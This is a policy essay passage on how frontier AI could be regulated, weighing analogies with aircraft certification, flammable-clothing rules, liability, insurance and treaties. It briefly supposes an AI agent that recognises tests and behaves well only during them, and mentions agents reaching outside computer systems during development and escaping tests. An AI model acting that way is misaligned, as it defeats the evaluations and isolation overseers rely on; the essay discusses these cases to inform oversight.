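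Regulators cannot fly a new aircraft tens of millions of times either, so they examine its design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers of aircraft software must connect every function to a written requirement and show that the software stays safe when a sensor fails or sends bad data. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of documentation for AI. But an AI model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can point to the part that will make it refuse to help with a weapon. Aviation's way of dealing with failures too rare to count is therefore especially hard to transfer to AI.

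A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which cloth cannot do but some cars have done. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Suppose an AI agent disobeys its instructions in 1 of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see one failure in 1,000 tests. If the limit were 1 in 500, the agent would pass, although its failure rate in ordinary tasks is five times the limit.

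Regulators can still base a rule on imperfect tests, because they learn much more from a failure than from a pass. If a model completes a realistic cyberattack for a tester, the tester knows it can do so, no matter how many other requests it refused. Governments have also regulated dangerous technology before they could measure the danger well. In 1838 Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers without defining a safe boiler. Boilers kept exploding, and an 1852 law required a pressure test.

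A government could therefore block models that show a particular dangerous ability, even if it could not certify other models as safe. It would still need agreed tests for each ability. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a case study of the FAA, lists the lack of such standards as a problem that could hinder AI safety work across the US government.

### Learning from accidents

According to MIT's *Stratospheric safety standards*, 1929 was the worst year on record for fatal air accidents, with 51. The same accident rate today would mean about 7,000 accidents a year. Congress had passed a law in 1926 to regulate air travel, so the first rules did not make flying safe immediately. Aviation improved over several decades, during which each crash killed a limited number of people and investigators could then find the cause.

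An AI catastrophe might not leave time to learn from mistakes. An activity with a 1% chance each year of an unrecoverable disaster has a 26% chance of one within 30 years, and an investigation afterwards would be of no use. Askell and colleagues likewise object that tracking failures after release could expose the public to irreversible harm. They also warn that automated systems can fail faster than people can react, as when trading programs crash a financial market.

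Defenders of the analogy can point out in reply that airlines and regulators now learn mainly from mistakes that hurt nobody, rather than from crashes, and that AI developers have plenty of small failures to study. Murdick and Vogel would copy aviation's mix of compulsory reports for high-risk incidents and confidential, voluntary reports for the rest. Gizmodo suggests that every AI product have a button that sends a report to the developer and to a shared safety organisation.

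Such a button would collect reports of many false or unsafe answers, but a person who had used a model to plan an attack would not press it. Developers would have to find those cases in their own records, and they might hesitate to report them if victims could use the reports in court. Aviation partly avoids this problem by separating accident investigation from legal liability. Regroup Playbook suggests the same for AI, with penalties reserved for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. But injured outsiders may then lose evidence they need to win compensation.

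Small failures also have to resemble large ones if they are to help prevent them. A crew that lands on a taxiway by mistake shows how another crew might cause a collision, but a chatbot that invents a legal case shows very little about whether a more capable system would break out of a test. Aircraft of one type fly for decades, so a repair stays useful, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. The lessons most likely to last are about arrangements that several models share, such as badly isolated test computers or agents with access to more systems than they need.

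People disagree about whether AI will ever be able to cause an unrecoverable disaster. Amodei thinks today's models still resemble aircraft, but that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. If they do, he would want stricter measures than the ones he now proposes.

### Danger before release

Flammable pyjamas are dangerous only when someone wears them, so a rule that applies at the point of sale can deal with most of the danger. But in 2026, AI agents reached other organisations' computer systems on several occasions while developers were still training or testing the agents, so a test before release would have come too late for those organisations.

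Kierans and colleagues argue that AI creates risks during development as well as in use. A thief could steal a dangerous model before its developer had finished testing it. A company might also use its most advanced system internally for a long time to speed up its research, while regulators could not see what the system did.

Aviation deals with part of this problem. A prototype has to fly before anyone can certify it, and US rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. The comparison therefore holds better if the AI rule covers several stages:

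| Stage | Aviation or clothing | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Test flights away from towns | Isolate agents from outside systems and protect models from theft |
| Use inside the company | No close equivalent | Test a model before it helps to build the next one |
| Release | Aircraft certificate or flame test | Independent tests, with a power to block |
| After release | Grounding or recall | Withdraw access and test again after major changes |

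Rules for earlier stages of development are more intrusive than rules for finished models. An inspector can test a finished model without learning how its developer built it, but she cannot supervise training without seeing the company's secret work. Many training runs may also be harmless, so inspecting all of them would waste effort.

A test before release would still be useful, because release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse a model. If one person in a million would try to make a weapon with it, a company with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while 500 million users would include about 500. Under Amodei's proposal, the power to block applies to deployment, while the security standards would also protect unreleased models.

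### Harm too large to pay for

An airline can insure against the loss of an aircraft and everyone aboard, but the worst AI accidents could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, as Askell and colleagues point out. So even a very rich developer could be what Shavell calls judgment-proof.

Suppose a disaster would cost $2 trillion, and a developer could halve its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5% by spending $3 billion a year. The precaution is worth $10 billion a year to society. If the developer could pay at most $200 billion in damages, the precaution would save it only $1 billion a year, so the threat of lawsuits would not be enough to justify the spending. Liability alone would justify it only if the developer could pay at least $600 billion.

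Even the largest developers might be unable to pay that much. A high share price mostly reflects the profits investors expect in future, and a disaster would destroy many of those profits just as the victims made their claims.

Liability could work much better for smaller accidents, such as a break-in at another company. Victims would know they had suffered a loss, and the developer could afford to compensate them. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court that followed this reasoning would not excuse an AI developer for skipping a cheap precaution just because its rivals skipped it too. Voluntary safety standards might also gain some legal force, since courts could use them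 to decide what care was reasonable.

Nuclear operators can be liable for harm that a third party causes if they failed to provide adequate security. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should likewise be liable for the misuse of their systems. But since 1957, US law has capped the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it could obtain. The cap gives victims quick compensation up to that amount but doesn't reduce the possible harm above it.

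A government could also require developers to carry insurance. The danger is that an insured firm may take less care because somebody else will pay for the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the firm, charging it less if it is careful, or refusing to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds.

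Trout finds less scope for this in product accidents, where customers already give firms some reason to be careful, than in catastrophes that harm outsiders. Airlines and clothing are therefore poor guides to what insurance could do for AI. Trout recommends requiring frontier developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. The law would forbid a developer from setting up its own private insurer, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

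In a mutual with five equal members, a $50 billion claim against one member would cost all five $10 billion each, so the other four would have a strong reason to check that member's work. The mutual would still have to charge careless members more than careful ones.

The main difficulty is setting the premiums when no AI catastrophe has ever happened. Critics of regulation by insurance, whom Trout cites, have found insurers that underpriced their cover to win customers or encouraged firms to comply only superficially. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not pay for the research. If the developer in the earlier example bought $100 billion of cover on top of the $200 billion it could pay itself, the precaution would save it at most $1.5 billion a year, only half of what the precaution costs. Compulsory insurance would therefore leave a smaller gap for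 a safety standard to fill.

### Rules that age and models that travel

The pass mark for ordinary clothing has stayed the same since 1954 and is no less useful now, because cotton still burns the same way. Rules for AI go out of date much faster. The California bill that Newsom vetoed covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a model as powerful as one that cost $150 million to train would cost about $74 million two years later, and the bill would not have covered it.

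Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large developers instead of particular models. American law already does this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Aviation partly supports their proposal, because an airline needs its own certificate in addition to the one for each aircraft. But a rule for large developers could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply or removed the safeguards from another company's model.

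It is also hard to say when a model has changed enough to need another test. The CPSC lets a manufacturer rely on earlier tests of a component, such as a button, and retest only what has changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an AI system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model that was harmless as a chatbot could become dangerous once somebody connected it to a web browser and a bank account, so an earlier test of the model would not be enough.

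A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas parents kept many of the pyjamas treated with Tris long after the ban. Developers lose this advantage over clothing manufacturers once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They cannot then recall every copy, and the copies do not wear out as pyjamas do.

Copies also cross borders easily. Aviation dealt with international travel by setting common standards. Regroup Playbook describes how more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944. Britain and the United States argued over who should control routes and fares, and largely left those questions to later deals between pairs of countries, but they could agree on matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences. ICAO's standards now fill 19 technical annexes, and national regulators enforce them.

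The Chicago meeting suggests that rival countries can agree on technical safety while they compete over everything else. But a country can refuse to let a foreign airliner land. It would find it much harder to keep out an AI model that had failed its tests, because people could download the model.

Countries may also weaken their rules because they fear losing a lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that such leads are too short to be worth the danger, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads are this short, strict rules in one country also cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. If foreign developers without such rules caught up after nine months, a national ban would delay the danger by at most nine months. That delay would be valuable if software companies used it to repair weaknesses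 that AI could exploit, but less valuable against a biological weapon if a vaccine took years to develop.

### What regulators would need to know

Critics of AI regulation doubt that any government could write a good standard. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, changing information they would need. It adds that large technology companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, and that slow procedures would stop agencies from correcting their mistakes. Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general law, such as the law on injury, contracts and fraud. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He agrees that regulators often lack the information to make the right decision, and gives this as a reason Anthropic at first asked only for transparency.

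Events in 2026 gave the critics an example. In June, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers, reported in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government had withdrawn public access to one Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to restrict one of its own to a small group of companies. In his view, officials had too few technical experts and were in effect licensing models without knowing what standard a safe one should meet. He expected them to refuse every request until they had such a standard. Ball makes these criticisms even though he considers the risks serious and wants the government to act. CSET also names a shortage of expert staff as an obstacle to regulating AI.

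Relying on general law still requires technical knowledge, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care faces many of the same technical questions as a regulator. The court has the advantage of knowing what went wrong, and it can work well for accidents that are limited and easy to trace. But a judgment after the fact comes too late for a harm that no developer could pay for or that nobody could reverse.

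Supporters of regulation can also choose rules that officials can enforce with less knowledge. A process rule might require a developer to isolate its test computers, record what its agents do and report any escape. An official could check this without being able to predict what the next model will do. A law could also require outside audits. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. As with California's law, though, a company could comply with a weak plan.

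Under another approach, the government would set the goals and license private organisations to test models. Amodei would accept either this or a government agency. Private evaluators could pay experts more than a government can and change their tests without waiting for new legislation. The CPSC already relies on more than 400 approved laboratories, but they apply tests that the government has written, while AI evaluators would have to invent many of their own.

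Evaluators might also compete by being lenient. Suppose a careful evaluator would pass 60% of a developer's models and a lenient one 90%, and each failure would cost the developer $1 billion in delayed sales. Choosing the lenient evaluator would save the developer an average of $300 million per model. The government could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself, retesting some of the models they passed and withdrawing the licence of any evaluator that missed serious dangers. It would need fewer experts for this than for testing every model itself, but the 737 MAX suggests it would be unwise to have none.
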